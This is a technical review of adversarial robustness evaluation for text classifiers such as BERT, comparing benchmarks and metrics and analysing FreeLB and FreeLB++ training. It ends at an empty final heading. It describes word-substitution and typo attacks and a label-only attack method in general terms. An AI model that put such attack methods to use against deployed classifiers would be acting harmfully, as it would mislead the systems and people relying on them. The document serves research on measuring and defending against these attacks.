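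Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, a public ranking of image classifiers centered on AutoAttack. They exclude models with zero gradients, models that make random choices when classifying, and models that solve an optimization problem for each input. In their experience, these features often defeat standard attacks without making a model much more robust. The ban on randomness would exclude RanMASK and the other ensembles that TextDefender admits.

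AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. The developers of one model had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack, and AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%. But Square Attack had succeeded on many images where the gradient attacks had failed, which suggested to Croce and colleagues that something was blocking the gradients. They ran Square Attack again from 30 random starting points instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning when it detects this pattern. The maintainers of RobustBench also invite outsiders to design attacks against particular defenses, and they list the lowest accuracy anyone has found. TextDefender runs the same three attacks on every defense, without adapting them to the defense being tested.

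Croce and colleagues mention language as a possible extension, but part of their method depends on images. They can limit every pixel to a change of 8/255 of its range and expect the correct label to stay the same. Text has no equally simple measure. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) still call it a great challenge to define which changes an attacker may make to text. To test CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, they used two of AutoAttack's attacks for the images but a separate attack of one to five character edits for the text. Other parts of RobustBench would carry over easily, because a text benchmark could run its attacks in sequence and publish the lowest known accuracy without gradients or pixel distances.

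### Measuring several types and degrees of change

TextDefender measures each defense at one setting per dataset. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, propose measuring robustness at many settings and for eight types of change:

- In characters: typos, lookalike characters, and misspellings that sound like the original word.
- In words: synonyms, words that a language model predicts from the context, and different inflections, such as "watched" for "watch".
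- In sentences: a new sentence structure, or an irrelevant statement at the end, such as "True is not False".

For each type of change, the toolkit RobTest makes at least 100 altered versions of a text at each of several degrees. It measures degree by the share of characters or words changed or, for whole sentences, by the distance between sentence vectors. The average score is the share of versions that the model classifies correctly. The worst-case score is the share of texts for which the model classifies every version correctly. A rule-based attack changes the text without using the model, while a score-based attack first uses the model's confidence to find the important words.

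Chen and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on 1,000 texts from each of three datasets. The table gives their results for the smaller of two RoBERTa models on film-review sentences with malicious typos. Without the typos, the model's accuracy was 95.3%.

| Characters changed | Rule-based, average | Rule-based, worst case | Score-based, average | Score-based, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
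| 5% | 90.1% | 35.5% | 71.7% | 66.3% |
| 10% | 84.5% | 13.5% | 60.0% | 45.0% |
| 30% | 65.5% | 0.4% | 53.9% | 18.8% |
| 60% | 54.4% | 0.1% | 48.0% | 5.8% |

When 5% of the characters are wrong, the model correctly classifies nine out of ten rule-based versions, but an attacker who can keep trying will fool it on most sentences. The table also shows how loose an upper bound on worst-case accuracy can be. At 5%, the score-based attack suggests a bound of 66.3%, but the rule-based attack, which uses no information about the model, lowers it to 35.5%. Chen and colleagues think the score-based figure is higher because that attack changes only certain important words and so searches a smaller space.

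Chen and colleagues combine the results for each type of change into one score. They start with the result at the highest degree of change, θ₁, and work down to the lowest, setting *V*₁ = θ₁ and *V*ₜ = β*V*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)θₜ. With β = 0.5, the result at 5% gets half the weight and the result at 10% gets a quarter, so the rule-based worst-case results above combine to 21.4%. They write that a smaller β puts more emphasis on heavily changed texts, but in their formula it puts less.

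Small changes get more weight because they are more likely to preserve the meaning. Three annotators checked 50 successful adversarial examples for each type and degree of change, and judged whether each kept its original label and the meaning that determined it. The table shows the share they accepted for the three types of word change.

| Words changed | Synonyms | Words predicted from context | Inflections |
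|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44% | 46% | 100% |
| 10% | 32% | 44% | 100% |
| 30% | 20% | 32% | 100% |
| 50% | 14% | 20% | 98% |

These ratings give reason to doubt TextDefender's limits of 10% and 30%, but they don't apply directly, because Chen and colleagues did not filter their examples by sentence similarity. They also show a weakness in the combined score, which gives synonyms and inflections at 5% the same weight even though the annotators rejected more than half of the synonym examples and none of the inflections. Chen and colleagues suggest using human ratings as the weights in future.

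RobTest does not yet replace TextDefender, because Chen and colleagues compared two sizes of an undefended model and left defenses for later work. It also tests each type of change separately. *TESTNAV* (2026) criticises TextAttack and several other test frameworks for doing the same, because they can't show how a model handles several types of change at once. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025) is a more direct successor to TextDefender. It calls the original benchmark too limited in scope and adds datasets, tasks, models and newer defenses. It concentrates on defenses that need no synonym list, so it largely avoids the need for a rule about who may see the attacker's list.

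## What the robustness metrics measure

Two papers can run the same attack under the same limits and still summarize the results differently. The main measures are calculated from three counts: the number of texts tested (*N*), the number the classifier labels correctly before the attack (*C*), and the number of those correct predictions that the attack changes to wrong ones (*S*).

- Clean accuracy = *C* / *N*
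- Accuracy under attack = (*C* − *S*) / *N*
- Attack success rate = *S* / *C*

If the classifier gets a text wrong from the start, the attacker has nothing to do. The text counts as an error in both accuracies, but it plays no part in the success rate. Any two of the three measures determine the third:

success rate = *S* / *C* = (*C*/*N* − (*C* − *S*)/*N*) / (*C*/*N*) = (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) / clean accuracy.

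Two more metrics measure the attacker's effort. The perturbation rate is the fraction of a text's words that the attack changed, and papers usually average it over the *S* successes. The mean query count is the average number of queries per attacked text, although some papers count only the successful attacks.

### Which texts belong in the denominator

Li and colleagues, the TextDefender team, define the success rate as the number of texts successfully changed divided by the number of "all texts attempted". Their undefended BERT's accuracy on AG News fell from 94.5% on clean texts to 19.1% under TextFooler, so the success rate would be 75.4% if the denominator included every test text. They report 79.6%, so they must have left out the texts that BERT had already misclassified. "Attempted" presumably means the texts that the attack did not skip. Morris and colleagues explicitly define an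 attack as a change to a correctly classified text.

The formula above gives 79.8%, slightly more than the reported 79.6%, probably because Li and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the whole test set and everything else on 1,000 random texts. A success rate of 79.6% implies that BERT got about 93.6% of that sample right before the attack.

The choice of denominator changes the attack success rate by about four points here, and by more for a less accurate model. If clean accuracy is 80% and accuracy under attack is 36%, the success rate is 55% when the denominator is the examples the model classified correctly before the attack, and 44% when it is all examples.

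The same formula can expose errors in published tables. Rearranged, it gives clean accuracy as *A* / (1 − *s*), where *A* is the accuracy under attack and *s* is the success rate. In one TextDefender experiment, a model trained with PGD-K, a relative of FreeLB, has 45.2% accuracy under TextFooler and a success rate of 55.3%. These figures imply a clean accuracy of 101%, so at least one is wrong. The IMDB results for RanMASK imply a clean accuracy of about 86.5%, but the table gives 92.3%. Accuracy on a random sample of 1,000 reviews would almost never differ that much from accuracy on the full test set.

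### How a worse model can have a better success rate

A defender wants high accuracy under attack and a low attack success rate, but the two measures can rank the same models differently. The first two rows of the table are TextDefender's results for TextFooler on AG News. The other two are invented cases that make the effect larger.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
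|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack examples | 94.4% | 38.6% | 58.9% |
| RanMASK | 91.7% | 37.9% | 58.7% |
| Invented model A | 95% | 38% | 60% |
| Invented model B | 80% | 36% | 55% |

Training on attack examples gives higher accuracy under attack, while RanMASK has a lower attack success rate. Model A classifies more texts correctly than model B both with and without an attack, yet its attack success rate is five points higher. The success rate counts only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack, so model B's initial mistakes leave the attacker fewer texts to break. The two metrics rank a pair of models differently when one model's lead in clean accuracy is proportionally larger than its lead in accuracy under attack.

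An extreme case is a program that labels every film review "positive". If half the reviews are positive, its clean accuracy is 50%, its accuracy under attack is also 50%, and the attack success rate is zero.

The success rate is therefore a reasonable way to compare attacks on one model, where *C* stays the same, but a poor way to compare defenses. A model can't raise its accuracy under attack by making mistakes, but that metric only covers the case where every text is attacked. If an attacker tampers with only a share *p* of the texts, overall accuracy is (1 − *p*) × clean accuracy + *p* × accuracy under attack. On the AG News figures, RanMASK has higher overall accuracy than an undefended BERT only if *p* exceeds 13%. Below that, its loss of 2.8 points in clean accuracy outweighs its gain in robustness.

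### Sampling error

An accuracy *A* measured on *n* random texts has a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 × √(*A*(1 − *A*)/*n*). The margin for the difference between two models is about 1.4 times as large if each model is tested on its own random sample. The table shows both margins for accuracies around 40%.

| Texts attacked | Margin for one accuracy | Margin for a difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±3.0 points | ±4.3 points |
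| 500 | ±4.3 points | ±6.1 points |
| 200 | ±6.8 points | ±9.6 points |

On AG News under TextFooler, FreeLB and three other defenses in TextDefender score between 31.0% and 31.8%, which is too close to rank them. The 0.7-point gap between training on attack examples and RanMASK is also too small to rank the two, as is the 0.2-point gap that reverses their order by attack success rate. The 19.5-point gap between training on attack examples and no defense is far outside the margin of error.

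Testing both models on the same texts usually reduces the margin of error, because only the texts on which they disagree affect the comparison. Even so, the 0.7-point gap, or seven texts in 1,000, would be significant only if the models disagreed on no more than about a dozen texts in total, and two defenses that work so differently surely disagree on many more.

Li and colleagues write that their own method, FreeLB++, beats all others on IMDB "by a large margin under all attackers". Its closest rival is SAFER, a certified defense that classifies many copies of a text with randomly substituted synonyms. FreeLB++ leads SAFER by 5.8 points under TextFooler, 2.9 under TextBugger and 1.4 under BERT-Attack. Even with 1,000 reviews for each model, only the TextFooler lead exceeds the margin of error.

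The three defenses that combine predictions on many copies of a review (SAFER, DNE and RanMASK) may have been tested on far fewer than 1,000 IMDB reviews. Their nine accuracies under attack in the IMDB table are all whole or half percentages, such as 39.5% and 27.0%. With 1,000 reviews, this would happen by chance about once in two million times. A sample of 200 would explain it, and using fewer reviews would be understandable because these defenses classify 16 copies of a review for every query. If SAFER's sample was that small, the margin of error for the 5.8-point lead is about 7.4 points, and none of the three leads is clear.

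These margins account only for the choice of test texts. Training also involves chance, so a second run of the same method can produce a noticeably different model. In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) trained each model five times on several language tasks. On one small dataset, the standard deviation between runs was 1.67 points for ordinary training. TextDefender gives a single figure for each defense and attack, so its results also have this uncertainty.

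The same arithmetic applies to comparisons of attacks. The genetic search leads TextFooler's search by 1.4 points under strict constraints, which is within the margin of 2.8 points, but by 3.9 points under TextFooler's own constraints, which exceeds it.

### Averages over successful attacks only

If the average perturbation rate covers only successful attacks, it depends partly on which texts the attack broke. A low rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean the attack was subtle, though readers often take it that way.

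Suppose an attack must change 1, 1, 2, 4 and 6 words to flip the labels of five 20-word texts. The perturbation rates are 5%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, which average 14%. If the attacker may change at most 15% of the words, or three per text, the attack fails on the last two texts and the average over the other three is 6.7%. The attack now looks about twice as subtle, although its changes to those three texts are the same. A defense that protected only the last two texts would lower the average in the same way, which could make the better-defended model look easier to fool.

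This happens in real results too. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) ran TextFooler against BERT on AG News with three query budgets.

| Queries allowed per text | Attack success rate | Words changed in successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16.10% | 6.27% |
| 200 | 36.23% | 10.21% |
| 300 | 55.93% | 14.38% |

With 100 queries, TextFooler succeeded only on the easiest texts, which need few changes. Larger budgets let it succeed on harder texts too, so a higher average number of changes doesn't mean the attack became less efficient.

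There are several ways around the problem. Yoo and colleagues compared search methods only on texts that every method had broken. Researchers can also report the success rate at several limits on the percentage of words changed. In the five-text example, it is 40% at a limit of 5%, 60% at 10%, 80% at 20% and 100% at 30%. For a single number, they can use the median and treat every failed attack as needing infinitely many changes. The median in the example is then 10% with or without the 15% cap. The median stops being informative when more than half the attacks fail, but the success rate then provides most of the useful information.

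### What the number of queries adds

Li and colleagues use the number of queries an attacker needs as a measure of robustness, reasoning that a model is harder to break if an attack takes more of them. The number matters in practice because, as Guo and colleagues point out, a real attacker may have to pay for each query, and sending many similar texts may expose the attack. A defense that can't stop an attack but forces it to use ten times as many queries may still be worth having.

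The mean query count is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes because it depends on many other things. The choice between greedy and genetic search alone can change it more than a hundredfold, and longer texts need more queries. Tighter constraints can lower the count while making success harder, although a low count is usually taken to mean an easy attack. When Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's constraints, its success rate fell sharply, but its query count also dropped, from 77 to 27, because most of the candidate words broke a constraint and never reached the model.

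Even when the attack and its limits are fixed, query counts and accuracy under attack can rank defenses differently. In TextDefender's AG News results, the synonym-region method ASCC had 37.0% accuracy under TextBugger and an undefended BERT had 23.5%, but TextBugger made fewer queries against ASCC (307) than against BERT (321). Similarly, TextFooler made 583 queries per text against RanMASK and 419 against FreeLB++, although FreeLB++ was 13.6 points more accurate.

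Query counts also leave out the computation a defense requires. RanMASK averages its predictions over 100 altered copies of each AG News text, so those 583 queries require about 58,300 classifications. An undefended BERT needs one classification per query.

The success rate at several fixed query budgets is more useful than the mean number of queries. In the TextFooler results above, tripling the budget from 100 to 300 queries more than tripled the success rate. The mean doesn't show this, or whether the queries went into successful attacks or long searches that failed.

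### How the original papers reported robustness

The papers that introduced these defenses reported different kinds of figures. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) reported certified accuracy, the share of texts whose predictions are provably correct under every allowed word substitution. Zhu and colleagues tested FreeLB without word substitutions. To measure robustness, they searched for the small shift in each text's word vectors that most increased the model's loss, the measure of error used in training, and reported the median of these largest increases.

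| | Zhu and colleagues: FreeLB | Ye and colleagues: SAFER | Li and colleagues: TextDefender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 2,000 gradient steps on the word vectors | None on SAFER itself; a proof covers every allowed substitution | TextFooler, TextBugger, BERT-Attack |
| Synonym set | None | Words with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 | Up to 50 replacements per word |
| Words the attacker may change | None | All | 30% on AG News, 10% on IMDB |
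| Measure of robustness | Median of the largest rise in loss | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack, success rate, queries |
| Sample | 227, 850 and 355 texts from three tasks | 1,250 IMDB and 6,500 Amazon reviews | 1,000 texts per dataset, as stated |

FreeLB's result can't be converted into any of the other measures. On the smallest of the three samples, the median rise in loss was 0.00030 for FreeLB and 0.00051 for ordinary training. This suggests that the FreeLB model's output changes less around each text, but it doesn't show how many texts an attacker could break by swapping words. Zhu and colleagues also tested only texts that every model classified correctly, which excluded the hardest ones.

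When certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are measured for the same model, texts and allowed substitutions, certified accuracy is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. SAFER's certified accuracy on IMDB was 87.35% with BERT. Ye and colleagues ran TextFooler on an undefended BERT, whose accuracy fell to 20.1%, and they conclude that SAFER's accuracy under the same attack must be at least 87.35%. This follows only if the attack takes its replacements from SAFER's synonym sets. SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler was 39.5% in TextDefender, where the defender doesn't know the attacker's list of substitutions and the scores for the altered copies of each text are averaged instead of put to a vote.

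Robustness figures for the same method can also mean different things in different papers. Jia and colleagues reported 75.0% accuracy on IMDB when they attacked their certified network with the genetic algorithm, while the SAFER paper reports a certified accuracy of 79.74% for their method. Certified accuracy is a proven minimum, so for the same network and synonym set it can't be higher than the accuracy under attack. The two papers defined the synonym sets differently and trained their networks separately, so these figures aren't directly comparable.

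On IMDB, SAFER has a certified accuracy of 81.16%, compared with 79.74% for this earlier method when both use the same type of small network. Ye and colleagues describe SAFER as clearly better, but the 1.4-point gap is smaller than the margin of error for a difference, which is about 3.1 points with 1,250 reviews. On Amazon reviews, the gap is 10.9 points on a much larger sample, which does support the claim.

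DNE, ASCC and SAFER all trained on the attacker's own synonym set, which is a large advantage. When Li and colleagues gave DNE this set, its accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 28.7% to 44.9%. Zhou and colleagues claimed that DNE was consistently better than existing defenses on both clean and adversarial texts, across several types of network. But the original results for DNE, ASCC and SAFER are not enough to determine whether any of the three was better than RanMASK, which needs no synonym set.

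### Checking a recent attack paper

LBA, the attack that Guo and colleagues introduced in 2026, uses only the classifier's predicted label, not its confidence scores. It replaces random words with synonyms until the label changes, then tries other synonyms and restores original words to find a version that is more fluent and closer to the original text. Guo and colleagues compared it with four other label-only attacks, and with TextFooler and TextBugger, which also use confidence scores.

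Some of the reporting is careful. Guo and colleagues test three query budgets and count every query, including those used for the first random changes. They also exclude an attack from the text-quality comparison if its success rate is more than 20% below the others, which removes the misleading 6.27% for TextFooler in the table above. The five label-only attacks all start the same way and have the same success rate, so their averages should cover the same texts. With 100 queries on AG News, LBA changed 14.30% of the words, compared with 25.42% for the next best of these attacks, which looks like a real improvement.

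Guo and colleagues don't define the success rate or report the models' clean accuracy, their accuracy under attack or any margins of error. They say they used 500 texts from each dataset. If they had divided by 500, every success rate would be a multiple of 0.2%, but one is 16.10%. The AG News figures for BERT fit a denominator of 472. If those are the texts BERT classified correctly before the attack, its clean accuracy was 94.4%, about what one would expect.

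The IMDB figures fit a denominator of 268 correctly classified reviews. If the attacks ran on 500 reviews, BERT would have classified only 53.6% correctly, hardly better than guessing, whereas it scored 92.1% in TextDefender. More likely, the attacks ran on about 290 reviews. Reporting the clean accuracy and the sample size would have resolved this.

LBA does not beat the best existing attacks on every measure, although Guo and colleagues claim it does. All five label-only attacks, including LBA, have the same success rate, and LBA's text is not always the most fluent. Against a small convolutional network on AG News with 300 queries, TextFooler succeeded slightly more often than LBA (89.21% compared with 88.33%). Its texts also had a lower perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the wording is to a language model (268 compared with 277). LBA changed fewer words and introduced fewer grammatical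 errors, and TextFooler had the advantage of access to the confidence scores.

A success rate also counts texts whose meaning has changed. When ten volunteers labeled 50 of LBA's altered film-review sentences, they gave the original label to 70.4% on average, compared with 67.5% for the best of the other attacks. Fifty sentences are too few to show that LBA preserves the original label better, but they are enough to show that many of its "successes" are doubtful. The AdvGLUE dataset's curated attack success rate, from 2021, avoids this problem by counting only examples that pass human checks.

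### The minimum a paper should report

A reader can interpret and compare robustness results if the paper gives at least these figures:

- the number of texts tested, how the researchers chose them, and the clean accuracy on those same texts;
- the accuracy under each attack, and the share of texts that survive all the attacks;
- the margin of error, and the number of times the researchers trained each model;
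- the success rate at several limits on words changed and on queries, with any averages marked as covering all attacks or only the successful ones;
- the attack's settings, including the source of its synonyms and the version of the toolkit;
- for a defense, whether it had access to the attacker's synonym list, and for a certified defense, the exact set of substitutions that the proof covers.

Researchers don't need to list the success rate separately, because readers can calculate it from the two accuracies. Better still, researchers could publish one line for each test text, with the prediction before and after the attack, the number of words changed and the number of queries. Anyone could then calculate all these measures with their preferred denominator and compare two models on the same texts.

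## Perturbing word embeddings during training

FreeLB++ had the highest accuracy under attack in five of TextDefender's six main comparisons (three attacks on two datasets). Li and colleagues created it by removing one limit from FreeLB. Both methods shift the word vectors during training without replacing any words, so it isn't obvious why either should protect against word-replacement attacks.

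### Searching for the worst shift

Let *X* be the vectors of all the word pieces in a text, *y* the correct label, θ the network's parameters and *L* the loss. Ordinary training looks for parameters that make *L* small on the training texts. Embedding-space adversarial training adds a shift δ to the vectors and solves

min over θ of E { max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*(*f*_θ(*X* + δ), *y*) },

where E is the average over the training texts. The inner part looks for the shift that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the network so that the loss stays low even there. The norm ‖δ‖ is the length of the shift, measured over all the words in the text together, and ε is the greatest length allowed. The label stays the same throughout, on the assumption that a small enough shift leaves the meaning intact.

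No formula gives the worst shift directly, so these methods approach it in steps, using a procedure called projected gradient descent (PGD). The gradient *g*(δ) is the direction in which a change to δ raises the loss fastest. Each step is

δₜ₊₁ = Π( δₜ + α *g*(δₜ) / ‖*g*(δₜ)‖ ).

Dividing the gradient by its own length gives every step the same length, α. The projection Π shortens any shift longer than ε to length ε and leaves others unchanged. With α = 0.03 and ε = 0.1, three steps in the same direction produce a shift of 0.09. A fourth step brings it to 0.12, and the projection shortens it to 0.1.

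PGD-K, which comes from research on images, takes *K* such steps and then trains the network on the last shifted version of the text. Every step needs a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient. Zhu and colleagues, who introduced FreeLB, estimate that this makes training about ten times slower, which is a serious obstacle for large language models.

### How FreeLB works

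When a backward pass computes the gradient for the shift, it can also provide the gradient for the network's parameters at almost no extra cost. PGD-K makes no use of the parameter gradients from the intermediate steps. FreeLB collects them. For each small batch of training texts, it does the following:

1. Draw a small random shift.
2. Run the network on the shifted vectors and compute both gradients.
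3. Add 1/*K* of the parameter gradient to a running total.
4. Move the shift one step in the direction that raises the loss, and project it back if it is too long.
5. After *K* rounds of steps 2 to 4, update the parameters once, using the total.

This procedure approximately solves

min over θ of E { (1/*K*) Σₜ max over δₜ in *I*ₜ of *L*(*f*_θ(*X* + δₜ), *y*) }, with *t* running from 0 to *K* − 1.

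Here *I*ₜ contains the shifts that are within α*t* of the random starting point and within the bound ε. The network therefore trains on *K* versions of each text, ranging from barely shifted to close to the worst case, as if the batch were *K* times larger. The name stands for "free large-batch" training. The method is "free" only compared with PGD-K, because each update still needs *K* forward and backward passes, while ordinary training needs one.

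Dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, complicates the search for the worst shift, because switching off different parts at every step means that each step uses a slightly different network. Zhu and colleagues therefore keep the same parts switched off for all *K* steps. On RTE, a small dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, median accuracy was 85.6% with ordinary training, 87.1% with FreeLB and 88.1% with FreeLB and this correction.

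The main claim for FreeLB was that it improves accuracy on ordinary text. For image classifiers, adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on unmodified images, by as much as 10% on one standard dataset and 15% on another. FreeLB raised BERT's overall score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, from 78.3 to 79.4. The larger RoBERTa model's score rose from 88.5 to 88.8, with seven FreeLB models combined for each task. BERT's gains were uneven. Its score rose from 66.4 to 70.1 on RTE but only from 93.5 to 93.6 on film-review sentiment, and its scores on a paraphrase task fell slightly.

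Researchers still use FreeLB in this way. Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, tested it on a network that judges whether an argument is logically valid. Adding FreeLB to one version of their system raised accuracy from 97.89% to 99.47%, which would be three more correct answers out of 190. A technique that needs less computation did equally well, and they left FreeLB out of the final system.

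### TextDefender's results

Li and colleagues tested FreeLB, PGD-K and two related methods, TA-VAT and InfoBERT. TA-VAT limits each word's shift separately and starts from shifts stored earlier in training. InfoBERT adds two loss terms meant to make the network rely less on noisy details of the input. The tables give clean accuracy and accuracy under attacks that stay within TextDefender's limits.

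| AG News | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended BERT | 94.5% | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% |
| PGD-K | 94.7% | 24.8% | 26.7% | 39.4% |
| TA-VAT | 94.8% | 31.0% | 34.2% | 45.0% |
| InfoBERT | 95.1% | 31.8% | 36.3% | 42.4% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 32.9% | 43.9% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 55.9% | 41.8% |

| IMDB | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
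|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended BERT | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| PGD-K | 93.2% | 26.0% | 18.9% | 21.0% |
| TA-VAT | 93.0% | 28.2% | 22.8% | 19.2% |
| InfoBERT | 92.0% | 19.2% | 12.7% | 11.3% |
| FreeLB | 93.0% | 29.4% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| FreeLB++ | 93.2% | 45.3% | 42.9% | 39.9% |

In Li and colleagues' own results, FreeLB improves robustness by 9 to 17 points on AG News and 16 to 19 on IMDB. These gains are far larger than the margin of error, although Li and colleagues call the robustness gains of the older methods "very insignificant". On IMDB, FreeLB even beats training on attack examples under all three attacks, which is surprising for a method designed to improve clean accuracy.

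Shifting word embeddings during training doesn't lower BERT's accuracy on ordinary text, but improves it only modestly. On AG News, FreeLB gains 0.2 points, which is well within sampling error even on the full test set of 7,600 news items. The gains of about one point on IMDB are more convincing, since that test set has 25,000 reviews.

### Removing the norm bound

FreeLB++ is FreeLB without the projection. The shift still can't grow indefinitely, because each step has length α. After *t* steps from a starting shift δ₀,

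‖δₜ‖ ≤ ‖δ₀‖ + *t*α,

so the number of steps times the step length now sets the limit. Li and colleagues used 30 steps on AG News and 10 on IMDB. (They call these numbers the "step size", but their tests make clear that they mean the number of steps.) On AG News, each parameter update therefore needs 30 forward and backward passes.

To test the effect of the bound ε, they trained PGD-K and FreeLB on AG News with several values. A bound of 1 gave exactly the same results as no bound, so the table combines the two.

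| Bound ε | PGD-K: clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | FreeLB: clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94.9% | 21.8% | 31.5% | 95.4% | 30.5% | 43.6% |
| 0.1 | 95.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% | 95.5% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| 1 or none | 95.2% | 45.2% | 45.3% | 94.9% | 45.8% | 42.5% |

*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* lists the default settings of the TextDefender software as five steps of length 0.03 and a starting shift of up to 0.05. The total shift therefore can't exceed 0.2, so a bound of 1 has no effect. Even 30 steps would reach at most 0.95. With a bound of 0.01, a single step already overshoots, and later steps can only change the shift's direction.

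Li and colleagues write that both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack increase with ε. That is true of TextFooler's results and roughly true of PGD-K as a whole, but not of FreeLB, whose clean accuracy falls from 95.4% to 94.9% without the bound. FreeLB's accuracy under BERT-Attack is slightly higher at the tightest bound than at any other, although these differences are within the margin of error.

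The number of steps matters too. For both methods without a bound, clean accuracy peaked at five steps, while accuracy under attack peaked at 30 steps for FreeLB++ and 10 for PGD-K. After that, more steps made both measures worse. The most robust setting therefore loses a little clean accuracy, but FreeLB++ still matches or beats the undefended model on ordinary text.

Li and colleagues suggest that adversarial training explores the space around each text. With few steps, the network trains only on points close to the original and fails when an attack makes larger changes. With too many, the shifted vectors no longer resemble the original text, so the network trains on examples unlike any input it will receive. This explanation fits the rise and fall in the step test, but they present it only as a possibility and don't test it separately. It also doesn't explain why the larger region didn't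 help FreeLB against BERT-Attack on AG News.

### FreeLB++ and its rivals

Li and colleagues claim in their abstract that FreeLB++ has the highest accuracy on both clean and adversarial examples for both datasets, by a significant margin. But under BERT-Attack on AG News, it ranks seventh of the eleven defenses, well behind RanMASK. TA-VAT and plain FreeLB are also ahead of it, though by too little to be sure of the order. On clean text, FreeLB++ only ties with InfoBERT on AG News and with PGD-K on IMDB. Li and colleagues are more careful when discussing the AG News results, claiming a large margin only under TextFooler and TextBugger.

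The comparison also favored FreeLB++ in its choice of settings. Li and colleagues chose the number of steps for FreeLB++ separately for each dataset, but took the other methods' settings from the original papers, most of which had used other tests. They report tuning on separate development data, which protects against fitting the test texts, but the other methods did not get the same tuning.

The norm bound could change how the defenses rank. PGD-K's accuracy under TextFooler is 24.8% in the main comparison but 45.2% in the norm test when the bound is loose. With 45.2%, it would have ranked second among all the defenses, and FreeLB++ would have led by 6.3 points instead of 13.6.

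The norm test also suggests that FreeLB++ gains much more robustness to word substitutions from the size of its shifts than from collecting the gradients. At the tightest bound, FreeLB is 8.7 points better than PGD-K under TextFooler. Without a bound, the difference is 0.6 points, and PGD-K is 2.8 points better under BERT-Attack, so collecting the gradients seems to make little difference. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, had found a clear advantage for FreeLB in embedding space. On one of their datasets, small shifts raised the loss far more after PGD-K training than after ordinary training. FreeLB++ scores 51.5% in the main comparison and unbounded FreeLB 45.8% in the norm test, and the 5.7-point difference probably comes from taking more steps.

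Plain FreeLB may also have had a tighter bound than its developers intended. Li and colleagues cite the FreeLB paper for 0.01 as a typical value of ε. Zhu and colleagues do use 0.01 when they measure robustness, but as a fraction of the length of *X* rather than an absolute length. In *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026) say that they took their FreeLB settings from the original paper, and they list bounds of 0.15 to 0.6 with three steps. If those are the published values, the bound in TextDefender's version of FreeLB was at least 15 times too tight, and part of the improvement in FreeLB++ comes only from restoring bounds that the original method already allowed.

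PGD-K's two results suggest how much accuracy can vary between training runs. Its accuracy under BERT-Attack is 39.4% in the main comparison and 31.5% in the norm test at ε = 0.01. If both used the same settings, as the text implies, two runs of one method differ by 7.9 points. FreeLB's two clean accuracies, 94.7% and 95.4%, differ by 0.7 points, which is more than the 0.6 points FreeLB++ gains over undefended BERT.

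### Why shifted vectors might protect against new words

Zhu and colleagues describe their embedding adversary as "strictly stronger" than one that edits text, because it can move vectors to places where no word lies. But it is stronger only if it can also do everything that a text attacker can. Suppose an attacker replaces *m* words, moving each vector from *v*ᵢ to *v*ᵢ′. The total shift has length

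√( ‖*v*₁′ − *v*₁‖² + … + ‖*v*ₘ′ − *v*ₘ‖² ),

and training covers the new text only if this length is within the permitted region.

A rough calculation suggests that the perturbations used in training are usually too small to cover an attacker's word replacements. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 are 0.63 apart. Two such replacements in one text produce a shift of 0.89, and 13, the most that TextDefender allows in an average news item, produce a shift of 2.3. FreeLB++'s thirty steps of length 0.03 add up to 0.9, so it could just reach a text with two close synonyms if the whole shift went into those two words. A bound of 0.01 doesn't cover even one replacement. BERT's vectors don't have length 1, so these numbers indicate only the scale of the problem.

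Shifting word embeddings cannot reproduce some word substitutions, however large the shift. BERT splits rare words into pieces, each with its own vector. If the replacement has more pieces than the original word, the new text has more vectors, and shifting the original vectors cannot add any. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* likewise attributes the limited success of these methods to shifts that may not represent real attacks on text.

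Training on small shifts can still help with larger ones. For a change *d* in the vectors, the loss rises by approximately the inner product of the gradient *g* and *d*, which is at most ‖*g*‖ × ‖*d*‖. Training on the worst small shifts tends to make the gradient smaller, which weakens the effect of changes in every direction, including those that lead to other words. The approximation gets worse as *d* grows, so training on larger shifts should protect better against word swaps, up to a point. The TextFooler results follow this pattern.

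The BERT-Attack results fit less well. Unlike TextFooler's replacements, BERT-Attack's needn't be near neighbours of the original word, so their vectors may be quite different from the original's. That could explain why, on AG News, FreeLB++ improves on FreeLB by 20 points under TextFooler but not at all under BERT-Attack. But on IMDB it improves by 18 points under BERT-Attack, so the distance between words can't be the whole explanation.

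Some of the protection may also come from disrupting the attack's search, which relies on small changes in the model's confidence. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* cites evidence that a badly calibrated model, one whose confidence doesn't match its accuracy, can hide those changes and look robust when it isn't. Li and colleagues don't check whether FreeLB++ has this effect, which they could do by adjusting the confidence scores before the attack or by testing the trained models on adversarial texts made for another model.

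### Later tests of FreeLB and FreeLB++

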